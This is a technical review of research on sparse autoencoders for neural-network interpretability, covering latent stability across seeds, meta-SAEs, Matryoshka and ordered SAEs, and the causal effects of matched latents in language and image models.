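| 512 | 0.91 "a" + 0.11 "as" + 0.08 "ab" | 96% | 88% |
| 2,048 | 0.92 "a" + 0.10 "ah" | 24% | 34% |
| 2,048 | 0.85 "ab" + 0.36 "a" | 87% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 0.84 "ap" + 0.34 "a" | 0% | 89% |

The first two latents point in almost the same direction, but the one from the wider dictionary doesn't fire on most words in "ab" and "ap". Its two neighbours fire on those words and now include about a third of the "a" direction. Decomposing the directions shows the extra "a" in the neighbours, but not that the general latent has stopped firing on those words.

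### What could settle which latents are atoms

A latent is atomic relative to a reference dictionary if it has no sparse decomposition in that dictionary. Leask and colleagues used a narrow dictionary as the reference, while Peng and colleagues used a wide one. Without an independent reason to choose one reference over the other, a latent can be atomic relative to one and compound relative to the other.

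Peng and colleagues argue for the wide dictionary because, if their recovery principle holds, the parts that persist in wider dictionaries deserve priority. They also note that directions within a family should become more independent as molecules separate. Among their best latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine between pairs fell from 0.14 at width 32,768 to 0.01 at width 131,072. However, $k$ doubled from 64 to 128 between those dictionaries, so width may not have caused the drop, and this is only one family of latents.

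They describe the latents of the widest dictionary only as proxies for indivisible units. Some probably depend on the random seed, since nearly half of the latents at width 32,768 had no counterpart when the seed changed. An even wider dictionary might split others.

There is also an ambiguity that more width would not remove. Suppose a "dog" feature occurs only together with a "pet" feature, with strengths $z_{\text{dog}}$ and $z_{\text{pet}}$ and directions $a_{\text{dog}}$ and $a_{\text{pet}}$. Peng and colleagues point out that for any $\lambda \ge 0$,

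$$z_{\text{pet}}a_{\text{pet}} + z_{\text{dog}}a_{\text{dog}} = (z_{\text{pet}}+\lambda z_{\text{dog}})\,a_{\text{pet}} + z_{\text{dog}}\,(a_{\text{dog}}-\lambda a_{\text{pet}})$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and both strengths equal to 1, the pet latent has an activation of 1.5 and the dog latent's direction contains minus half of "pet". Both versions use the same number of latents and fire on the same inputs. Even if the atomic theory is right, the data determine when the two latents fire but not the direction of the more specific one, and a meta-SAE takes only the directions as input.

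*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* gives a reason not to treat the widest dictionary as the reference. Using a convex version of the dictionary-learning problem, it shows that widening an SAE refines its categories until each ray of the data (all activations that point in exactly the same direction) has its own latent. At that limit, the dictionary would list individual activations, with "large blue square on the left" as one entry.

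The two theories disagree because they assume different objectives. An L1 penalty always favors a latent that points straight at an activation. Peng and colleagues instead limit the number of active latents to $K$, so more specific latents bring no further gain once the atoms can reconstruct every input within that limit. The end point of widening the dictionary therefore depends partly on how the researcher measures sparsity.

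Sparsity might also reconcile the two sets of experiments. Peng and colleagues think a wide dictionary learns molecules if too few latents are active per input, and they predict this for Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. The GPT-2 SAE that Leask and colleagues decomposed had about 42 active latents per token. If that is too few, latents such as "Einstein" could be molecules even in a dictionary of 49,152. One could test this by training SAEs of that width with 42, 100 and 200 active latents per token and running the same meta-SAE on each. If the theory is right, the meta-SAE should explain a smaller share of the variance as the number of active latents rises.

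### Matryoshka SAEs

If merging results from the training objective, a different objective might prevent it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one dictionary that has to work at several widths at once. They number the latents and choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of widths, such as 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors that result from using only the first $m$ latents, for each width $m$ in the set:

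$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\|x - b^{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i\le m} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Suppose "blue" and "square" are among the first 2,048 latents and "blue square" comes later. In an ordinary SAE, the "blue square" latent could fire alone. Here, that would leave the first 2,048 latents unable to reconstruct a blue square, which would raise the first term of the loss. Since "blue" and "square" have to fire anyway, the "blue square" latent would add little.

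Bussmann and colleagues used meta-SAEs to test whether Matryoshka SAE latents are harder to decompose than ordinary ones. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with the same width and sparsity, then trained a meta-SAE on each with a quarter as many latents and an average of four active. The meta-SAEs explained 55 percent of the variance in the ordinary SAE's decoder directions and 42 percent in the Matryoshka SAE's. This share rose with dictionary width for ordinary SAEs but stayed about the same for Matryoshka SAEs.

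The 55 percent matches Leask and colleagues' figure only by coincidence, because their meta-SAE had about one latent for every 21 directions. A meta-SAE with one latent for every four directions can explain about 25 percent just by copying a quarter of them. Above that baseline, the shared structure is 30 points for ordinary SAEs and 17 for Matryoshka SAEs, a larger relative difference than between the raw figures, though the Matryoshka latents are still far from independent of one another.

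The effect on absorption is bigger. With 40 active latents per token on Gemma 2 2B, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs needed one latent on average to represent a first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK SAEs. However, they explained slightly less of the variance (70 percent instead of 72) and took about 50 percent longer to train.

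The scale at which a Matryoshka latent counts as basic is still partly a design choice, because the researcher decides how general the first latents are. With three nested widths instead of five, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions better but had more absorption. With ten, absorption was slightly lower than with five, but the model's predictions and the automatic descriptions of latents were both markedly worse. Bussmann and colleagues chose five as a compromise between these measures.

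### Penalising latents that a meta-SAE can rebuild

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, builds the meta-SAE into training. A small meta-SAE learns to reconstruct the main SAE's decoder directions while the main SAE is still learning, and the main SAE pays a penalty for each direction that is easy to reconstruct. For direction $d_i$ with meta-reconstruction $\hat{d}_i$, the penalty is

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|d_i-\hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

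and the main SAE's loss includes the average of these, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda_2$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a direction of length one, the penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0.64 if 45 percent of the squared length is missing, and 0.37 if the meta-SAE finds nothing. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE, with the meta-SAE frozen, and five for the meta-SAE.

Levinson trained SAEs with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 Large, a bigger version of GPT-2 Small, using 1,800 meta-latents. The best setting had these effects compared with an ordinary SAE:

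| Measure | Ordinary SAE | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between the firing of two latents (absolute value) | 0.00227 | 7.5% lower |
| Score for automatic descriptions, from −1 to 1 | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.097 | 9.3% higher |
| Rise in the model's prediction loss when the SAE replaces its activations | 2.5% | 3.1% |

The first result looks weaker when compared with more ordinary SAEs. Levinson trained four more to measure variation between runs, and they averaged about 0.00215. The SAE with the penalty is only about 2 percent below that average. The gain in description scores is also small, since just 51.6 percent of matched latents scored higher with the penalty. On Gemma 2 9B, the scores rose by 8.6 percent, but the SAEs were not fully trained and the effects on correlated firing were mixed.

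With a stronger penalty ($\lambda_2 = 1$), latents fired together more than in the ordinary SAE, and reconstruction error rose by 13 to 20 percent. Levinson argues that some shared geometry reflects real structure in the data, so forcing those directions apart damages the dictionary. This fits the idea that a good dictionary should contain some related directions, such as those for a general feature and its special cases. Levinson also allows that "Einstein" may be a good use of a latent even though it has parts.

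Most of the examples of improved latents come from splitting a latent that covered alternative uses of a word, rather than one that combined features present together. The ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", and with the penalty there were separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". A latent for "let" split into three, for suggestions, moving on to a new topic and giving permission. In Gemma, "cookies" split into the food and the browser files. These splits are easy to understand, but the new latents aren't always easier to describe. The single "too" latent scored 0.73, and its two replacements scored 0.68 and 0.17. The "let" latent scored 0.64, and its three replacements scored 0.65, 0.50 and 0.27.

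## Are the latents that reappear the ones that matter to the model?

On average, latents that reappear across seeds contribute more to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than latents that don't. But many latents that don't reappear still respond to something people can describe, and two latents with similar directions can have quite different effects when researchers remove them.

### Are unmatched latents junk?

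Paulo and Belrose used the language model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to test whether unmatched latents are interpretable. The model wrote a short description of a latent based on 40 text samples that activate it. It then used the description to predict which of 200 passages activate the latent. Half of them do, so guessing would give a score of 0.5.

They did this for every latent in two of their SAEs on Pythia 160M. The descriptions scored 0.72 on average, and a quarter scored above 0.8. Latents shared by more seeds scored higher on average, but many found in only one SAE also scored well. One of them responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its best match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Such examples show that a single training run can miss readable latents, but not how common these latents are, because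 Paulo and Belrose picked the examples for their contrast.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the descriptions of stable and unstable latents in one of their GPT-2 SAEs. Perfect description scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents. The two groups also differed in subject, even among latents whose descriptions scored above 0.7. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of descriptions of unstable latents and 11 percent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 percent respectively. One unstable latent responds to words starting with "Tor", and others respond to punctuation or capital letters. One stable latent responds to expressions of purpose such as "so as to". GPT-5 sorted 88 of 100 latents into the correct group using only their descriptions.

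However, most unstable latents are readable too. The 0.7 cut-off kept 1,020 unstable latents and 6,547 stable ones. If Gerasimov and colleagues scored the whole dictionary, these are about 64 percent of the unstable latents and 77 percent of the stable ones.

Latents that respond to spelling can also matter to the model, since the work on absorption showed that Gemma 2 2B uses first-letter information. There are far more word fragments than a dictionary of 16,384 latents can cover, so the seed may determine which fragments get a latent.

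### Readable descriptions from an untrained network

A latent can be readable without reflecting anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. They scored the descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. Descriptions of latents from the random networks scored lower than those from the trained networks when the models were small, but about as well when they were large. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it occurred.

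That control suggests why random networks do so well. An untrained network still gives every occurrence of a word the same starting vector, so an SAE can learn latents that fire on a single word, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In random networks, latents fired on only one or a few tokens at every depth.

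Even on trained networks, a good score does not require a well-trained SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) restricts either the latents' directions or their activation patterns to random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72.

The description scores are at least repeatable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the same test five times on one SAE and found a mean score of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. But a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, and Chanin could not check this test against synthetic data with known features, as was done for other SAE benchmarks, because it needs real text.

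Reappearance separates trained from untrained networks much better. In Gerasimov and colleagues' control, the share of stable latents fell sharply on an untrained GPT-2. Heap and colleagues did not compare seeds, so the evidence for this drop comes only from GPT-2.

One possible reason that latents for single words fail to reappear is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, while the SAEs had 16,384 latents. If a random network gives each token its own direction, with little to group them, the SAE has to leave out or merge many tokens, and which ones it leaves out or merges can vary by seed. Neither group tested this explanation.

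### Removing stable and unstable latents

To measure how much the two kinds of latent matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set the activations of randomly chosen latents to zero and decoded what remained. They compared this reconstruction with the original activation, then replaced the original with it in GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

They removed either $N$ stable latents or $4N$ unstable ones. Removing equal numbers would have biased the comparison against the unstable latents, because stable ones fire about 2.4 times as often. Removing four times as many unstable latents deletes about 1.6 times as many activations, which partly makes up for unstable latents also tending to fire less strongly.

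Even so, removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and raised the prediction loss only modestly. Removing far fewer stable latents worsened both much more. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated each removal with ten random draws. They also tested rescaling each reconstruction to its original length, because deleting latents usually shortens the vector.

The result for explained variance is partly a consequence of how SAEs learn. A latent may be unstable because it contributes little to the reconstruction, as the evidence on crowded regions suggested. The result for prediction loss is more informative, because SAE training does not use the model's predictions.

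A latent with a small average effect can still have a large effect on a few tokens. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 10,000, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 2, which makes the correct next token about seven times less likely. The average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.0002. For someone looking for rare but dangerous behaviour, such a latent could be the most important one in the dictionary.

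The directions of unstable latents can also be useful for reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues initialized a new SAE with latents that often reappear and trained it briefly. Some latents moved towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that reducing the SAE's error required some of those directions.

### Does removing a latent's match have the same effect?

The masking experiment measures how much latents matter, but not whether a latent and its counterpart from another seed do the same thing. Li tested this in November 2026 on DINOv2 and SigLIP, image models from Meta and Google that divide an image into patches and represent each patch with a vector.

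Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each SAE, and paired each with its one-to-one match in the other four. That gives 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li removed the first latent's contribution from every patch vector at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in output, $\delta$. Li then restored the original vectors, removed the match instead, and recorded its effect, $\delta'$. The output error compares the two:

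$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

Both sums run over all the output vectors of 500 images that Li had not used to train the SAEs. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. For example, a match barely passes if removing it changes the output in the same direction but by half as much.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
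| Latents per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average active latents per vector | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | 20% | 52% | 79% |
| Pairs that pass | 12% | 41% | 70% |
| Share of the close pairs that pass | 59% | 79% | 89% |

In these settings, every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7. Most of the variation in the pass rate therefore comes from how many latents have a close match. The SAEs with the most active latents have the fewest close matches, as in the language-model experiments. Between 11 and 41 percent of close matches still fail. Tightening the error bound to 0.1 or loosening it to 0.5 changes the pass rates but not their order.

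The controls rule out the possibility that removing almost any two latents would have similar effects. Li matched the sampled latents to SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches among the sampled latents, none of the 4,608 pairs passed, although 11 to 70 percent of the correctly matched pairs for the same latents did. SAEs trained on random Gaussian vectors produced one passing pair out of 5,120. The contrast is much sharper than in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where SAEs with random components did about as well as trained ones.

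A latent can also pass with one seed and fail with another. Only 8, 33 and 57 percent of the sampled latents passed with all four other SAEs. These SAEs were trained on 4,000 images, or roughly a million vectors, so more data might raise the rates. Nobody yet knows whether the same rates hold for language models.

*PhysSAE*, the study of networks that solve physics equations, describes the effects of removing latents as stable, although only 1 to 2 percent of its latents had a match above 0.7 across SAE seeds. It measures that stability across physics networks trained from different seeds, so it doesn't show that two SAEs trained on the same network contain latents with the same effects.

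### Why similar directions can have different effects

The formula given earlier for the difference between two latents' contributions, $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, explains most of the failures. Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the agreement in firing and $r$ is the relative strength. Li calls the result the layer error because it compares the latents at the layer the SAE reads, before later layers run.

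For given directions and activation patterns, the layer error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1-(c\rho)^2$. An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. At a decoder cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold for a shared latent, the error is at least 0.51 however well the activations agree, so meeting the threshold does not show that two latents make nearly the same contribution.

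A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two pairs both have $r = 1$:

| Decoder cosine $c$ | Agreement in firing $\rho$ | Layer error | At most 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.29 | No |

The pair with the more similar directions has the larger error because its latents agree less about where to fire.

Li compared two rules for predicting which pairs would pass. The first predicted a pass when the decoder cosine was at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine was at least 0.71, thresholds fitted on a separate set of pairs. It was wrong for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, mostly because it rejected pairs that passed. The second predicted a pass when the layer error was at most 0.25, and was wrong for 23 to 34. Li added the second rule after seeing the main results, but it also made fewer errors than the first on 500 new images and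 on a second sample of latents.

Much of the information comes from agreement in firing. On the new images, a rule based on $\rho$ alone made 41, 57 and 45 errors in the three settings, against 65, 56 and 81 for the rule based on directions. The difference between the two measures also matters for judging training, because *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that longer training makes decoder directions agree more across seeds, while agreement in activations and function lags behind.

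The layer error can miss failures because later layers may amplify a small difference. Li found eight pairs where the two tests consistently disagreed and checked them on a third set of images. The disagreement persisted for one pair, which had a layer error of 0.18 and an output error of 0.45. The layer error takes far less compute, so Li recommends screening pairs with it and running the full test when the effect of an edit matters.

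Another problem is that researchers often measure a latent's effect by removing it only at the token where it fires most strongly, and that token depends on the SAE. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting weights, changing one training choice in each. When Noël compared the same latent in two of the SAEs, it fired most strongly on the same token only 14 percent of the time.

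With tokens chosen separately for each SAE, 7.6 percent of the variation in measured effects appeared to come from latents behaving differently in different dictionaries. When Noël measured the same latents at shared tokens, the estimate dropped to zero. On Gemma 3 1B, it dropped from 11.9 to 2.4 percent. Comparing latents at the tokens where they activate most strongly can exaggerate the disagreement between dictionaries. Li avoids this by adding up the effects over all output vectors.

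### Replacing one latent with several

A latent might fail the test because the second SAE has split it into several narrower ones. Li therefore tried two replacements that use more than one latent. One combines up to eight latents from the second SAE, adding at each step the one that brings the combined contribution closest to the original. The other fits a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights.

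| Pairs that pass, out of 2,560 | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single match | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Up to eight latents | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Weighted sum of all latents | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

The replacements hardly help. For latents with no close match, even the weighted sum passed for at most 11 pairs in any of the three settings, which had 2,048, 1,222 and 544 pairs. So a simple split is not the usual reason a latent lacks a match in these SAEs.

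This also limits what we can conclude from the finding that unstable latents share a subspace across seeds. The vectors in these models have 768 dimensions and each SAE has at least 3,072 directions, so a weighted sum of one SAE's directions can almost certainly reproduce any single direction in another. But the sum must also be active on the same patches as the original latent, and each latent in the second SAE fires according to its own encoder. Two dictionaries can therefore cover the same space even if neither can reproduce the effect of removing one of the other's latents.

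### What reappearance is evidence for

If a latent reappears in nearly every run, the activations and the training objective determine its direction, whatever the starting weights. Few latents reappear when GPT-2 is untrained, which suggests that the architecture and the text alone do not produce many stable ones. A stable latent therefore probably reflects something the network learned, and the masking results suggest that the network's predictions usually depend more on stable latents than on unstable ones.

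But the training objective can also lead every run to the same misleading latent. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the seed, so many seeds could produce a "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short". Latents that reappear across seeds can also depend on the dictionary's width. In Peng and colleagues' embedding experiments, about a third of the latents in the narrowest dictionary reappeared with a new seed but not in every wider dictionary.

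A latent can even have the right direction and never fire when its feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) showed this with a toy network that stores 22 known features in eight dimensions. For each feature, Bal found the latent whose direction matched best and checked whether it fired when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never did. In a degraded one, 17 never did, including some with cosine similarities to their feature above 0.99.

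One cause is that the network stores some features as pairs pointing in opposite directions. Bal's matching ignores the sign of the cosine, so a latent for one feature also counts as a perfect match for its opposite, even though it can't represent that opposite because its activation can't be negative. Keeping the sign would remove this error, but it wouldn't reveal the other latents in the degraded SAE that failed because they were never among the $k$ most active.

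Bal found a smaller version of the problem in a published SAE for GPT-2 Small. Seven of 83 concepts had a latent with a closely matching direction, and one of those latents never fired for its concept. In the toy network, Bal could still produce a feature's effect by adding or subtracting the direction of a latent that never fired for it, but monitoring that latent's activations would always miss the feature.

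## Can dictionaries be trained to agree, and does agreement make them right?

Several training methods make SAEs from different seeds agree more closely, but most reduce reconstruction accuracy or leave fewer latents working. Closer agreement is also limited evidence that the latents are right, because runs with the same starting point or constraint can agree without having found the network's features.

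### Penalising disagreement

The most direct method is to train several SAEs side by side and penalise them for differing. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, added this term to the loss of $N$ SAEs:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{A<B}\big(1 - s(A,B)\big)$$

Here $s(A,B)$ is the mean maximum cosine similarity between two dictionaries, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. They also restarted any SAE in which too many latents stayed inactive early in training.

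Their reason was that agreement seemed to be a sign of correctness. They trained two ordinary TopK SAEs on synthetic activations built from 512 known features in 256 dimensions. Latents that more closely matched one in the other SAE also tended to match a true feature more closely (correlation 0.625). But some latents agreed across the two SAEs and matched no true feature. These were rarely active, and there were about 15 per SAE in some runs and about 5 in others.

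On GPT-2 Small, Marks and colleagues trained five SAEs together, with $k$ from 6 to 30. The penalty lowered the reconstruction error from 0.00160 to 0.00132 at $k = 6$ but raised it from 0.00105 to 0.00114 at $k = 30$. All these SAEs were poor because they were trained on only 2 million tokens. Inserting their reconstructions into GPT-2 raised its prediction loss from 3.12 to between 9 and 11, with or without the penalty.

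SAEs trained under this penalty are not independent, so their agreement is not evidence about the data. A fair comparison would train two separate groups from different seeds and measure agreement between the groups.

### Putting the latents in order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extended the idea behind Matryoshka SAEs. Those have to reconstruct the activation at a handful of nested widths. The ordered SAE has to do so with the first latent alone, the first two, the first three and so on:

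$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\Big\|x - \sum_{i\le \ell} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|_2^2$$

The weights $p(\ell)$ set how much each width counts, so each latent has its own place in the order, with the most useful first.

Measures of agreement already ignore the order of latents, so fixing that order can't raise agreement by itself. Any gain must come from the ordering constraint favouring some directions over others.

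Wang and colleagues state a theorem that if the spark condition holds, the best solution under this loss recovers the true features in order of frequency. This can't be right in general, because the loss also depends on how strong the features are. Suppose one feature occurs on 10 percent of inputs with strength 1 and another on 5 percent with strength 10. A single latent leaves an average squared error of 5 if it represents the first feature and 0.1 if it represents the second, so the loss favors the rarer feature. The order does match frequency when all features have similar strengths, as in their synthetic data.

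On Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues compared nine seeds of each SAE type, with 4,096 latents and $k = 80$. The ordered SAEs learned their latents in a similar order from seed to seed, but agreed less overall than Matryoshka SAEs did. Only their first thousand or so latents agreed better across seeds than those of a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen widths. On Pythia 70M, this advantage ended after about 128 latents. The ordered SAEs also reconstructed slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar losses.

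### Constraining the weights

Jedryszek and Crook penalised the sum of the squared weights. Because their training fixes every decoder direction at length one, the penalty acts only on the encoder, shrinking every row. A latent that contributes too little to the reconstruction collapses to zero.

On Pythia 70M, the share of live latents that passed the strict test for a shared latent, which compares both encoder and decoder, rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But at $k = 40$, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose only from fewer than 330 to about 600, and most of the percentage gain comes from the smaller dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar ones, but they did not train one.

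Their baseline was also weak, with fewer than 10 percent of its latents having a decoder cosine above 0.7 with a latent from another seed. Lim and colleagues found counterparts for 64 percent of latents on the same layer of Pythia 70M, with half the width and $k = 64$. The penalty may partly have made up for poor training.

Nelson and colleagues tried to bring SAEs closer to the conditions under which theory guarantees a unique dictionary. They made three changes to a TopK SAE, each added to the one before:

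1. Latent activations can be negative, and the SAE keeps the $k$ largest in absolute value. One latent can then represent a direction and its opposite, which would otherwise take two.
2. A penalty pushes latents that are likely to be active together towards perpendicular directions, which makes it harder for two different codes to give the same reconstruction.
3. The encoder runs for five steps instead of one. Each step takes account of which latents were active in the last, so a latent can stop responding to something that another already explains.

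On synthetic data with 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, the mean cosine between matched latents from different seeds rose from 0.61 for TopK to 0.999 with all three changes. The synthetic features had both positive and negative strengths, which favours an SAE whose latents can be negative. Results on Pythia 160M were mixed:

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Mean cosine of matched latents | Overlap of active latents |
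|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| And perpendicularity penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| And five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The last column is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either, after matching. With 40 active latents per token, an overlap of 0.398 means that the two SAEs share about 23 of them, and 0.631 means about 31. Allowing negative activations increased agreement the most but raised the error by 7 percent. The five-step encoder had the lowest error and the lowest agreement. On the image model DINOv2, allowing negative activations again raised both agreement and error, and the five-step encoder again had the lowest of both.

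Nelson and colleagues conclude that training fails to reach a solution that the encoder could express. Another possible reason is that real activations, unlike the synthetic data, are not exact sparse sums.

*Aligned Training* (2026), by Brzozowski and Chung, fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction at 1. If offsets are zero, an input of $t\,d_i$ then gives latent $i$ an activation of $t$, so the latent exactly reconstructs its own direction. In ordinary SAEs this product is close to zero for many latents, so they respond to one direction and write another. Brzozowski and Chung report better reconstruction, almost no dead latents and closer agreement across seeds, on several models and widths. If these results hold up, SAEs can be trained to agree more closely across seeds without reconstructing less accurately.

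### Combining several runs

Other methods leave the training objective alone and combine finished SAEs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, show that averaging the reconstructions of several SAEs gives the same result as one SAE that contains all their latents, with each activation divided by the number of SAEs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\hat{x}^{(s)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} b^{(s)} + \sum_{s}\sum_{i}\frac{f_i^{(s)}(x)}{n}\,d_i^{(s)}$$

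Combining SAEs from different seeds into one keeps latents that only one seed found, but it also keeps every seed's copy of the latents that all seeds found. Four SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, become one with 65,536 latents and 256 active per token.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead keep the latents that reappear most often. They go through the latents of several SAEs and add each to a pool unless its cosine similarity with a latent already in the pool is 0.7 or more. They then estimate how often each pooled latent reappears among the source SAEs and initialize a new SAE with the 16,384 most reproducible ones. They tune this SAE on about 2 million tokens, compared with 1 billion for the original SAEs.

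The pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. On SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, it scored higher on automatic descriptions (0.850 vs. 0.818) and on finding known concepts with a single latent (0.673 vs. 0.656). It scored lower on two tests that remove latents (0.258 vs. 0.269, and 0.090 vs. 0.107). Starting training from the least reproducible latents worked worse than starting from random weights.

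Gerasimov and colleagues tried changing the loss to give more weight to errors in directions along which the activations vary little, since unstable latents contribute little to the ordinary loss. This could make fewer latents unstable, but the dictionaries explained substantially less variance. Pooling avoids this trade-off, but they stress that it does so only by using several runs, and that this doesn't show a single run could do the same.

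Pooling also discards latents for being rare across seeds. It could remove a latent like the one for country names in Supreme Court citations, which Paulo and Belrose found in only one of two SAEs. Someone auditing a model for unusual behaviour might prefer the ensemble, even with its duplicates.

### Archetypal SAEs and the shared start

The largest reported gain came from restricting where latents can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, required every decoder direction to be a weighted average of data points. They first summarised the activations by 32,000 cluster centres, found with the k-means algorithm. If $C$ lists these centres as rows, the dictionary is

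$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. The correction $\Lambda$ is zero in the strict version and small in the relaxed one. With centres at (4, 0) and (0, 4), for example, a strict latent can lie at (2, 2) but not at (−1, 0), where there are no data.

On DINOv2, the mean cosine between matched latents across runs was 0.927 for the relaxed SAE and 0.542 for TopK, while the variance explained was almost the same (89.3 and 89.5 percent). Fel and colleagues also tested known features by making collages of four objects and checking whether some latent could be used to detect which objects were present. Accuracy was 94 percent for the relaxed SAE and 81 percent for TopK. Always answering "absent" would score about 70 percent, since most objects are absent from any one collage.

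The agreement has a simpler explanation. In Fel and colleagues' implementation, every run starts with the same dictionary, in which each latent is exactly on a cluster centre. The encoder weights and the order of the data vary between runs. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tested how much this shared starting point matters. The distance in their results is one minus the mean cosine between matched latents, so 0 means identical dictionaries.

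| SAE | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 $R^2$ | Pythia 160M distance | Pythia 160M $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary SAE that starts from the shared centres agrees better across runs than the archetypal one and reconstructs more accurately. With random starts, the archetypal constraint slowed the convergence it was meant to produce. When Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs this way on Pythia for 50 million tokens, the distance to the nearest latent in the other run fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and to about 0.17 for ordinary ones.

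They also found that the measure can overstate agreement. Activations often lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, and cosine then mostly reflects that common offset. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. The average cosine between pairs of cluster centres was 0.36 for Pythia and 0.30 for DINOv2, and about zero after subtracting the mean. Fel and colleagues say they standardised their data, which would prevent this. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code, so it is unclear whether the published 0.927 is inflated.

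Gerasimov and colleagues ran small experiments, with one image class for DINOv2 and one layer of Pythia, and they did not tune the settings. They could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text activations. They also did not repeat the collage test. K-means alone scored only 77 percent on that test, so the cluster centres by themselves don't explain the archetypal SAE's score. Whether archetypal SAEs find better latents is therefore still open, but the claim that they make independent runs converge has little support.

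### Gemma Scope's single seed

Shared starting weights are also a concern for Gemma Scope, because all its SAEs used the same seed. That seed gives SAEs of the same shape the same starting weights, but SAEs of different widths may start differently.

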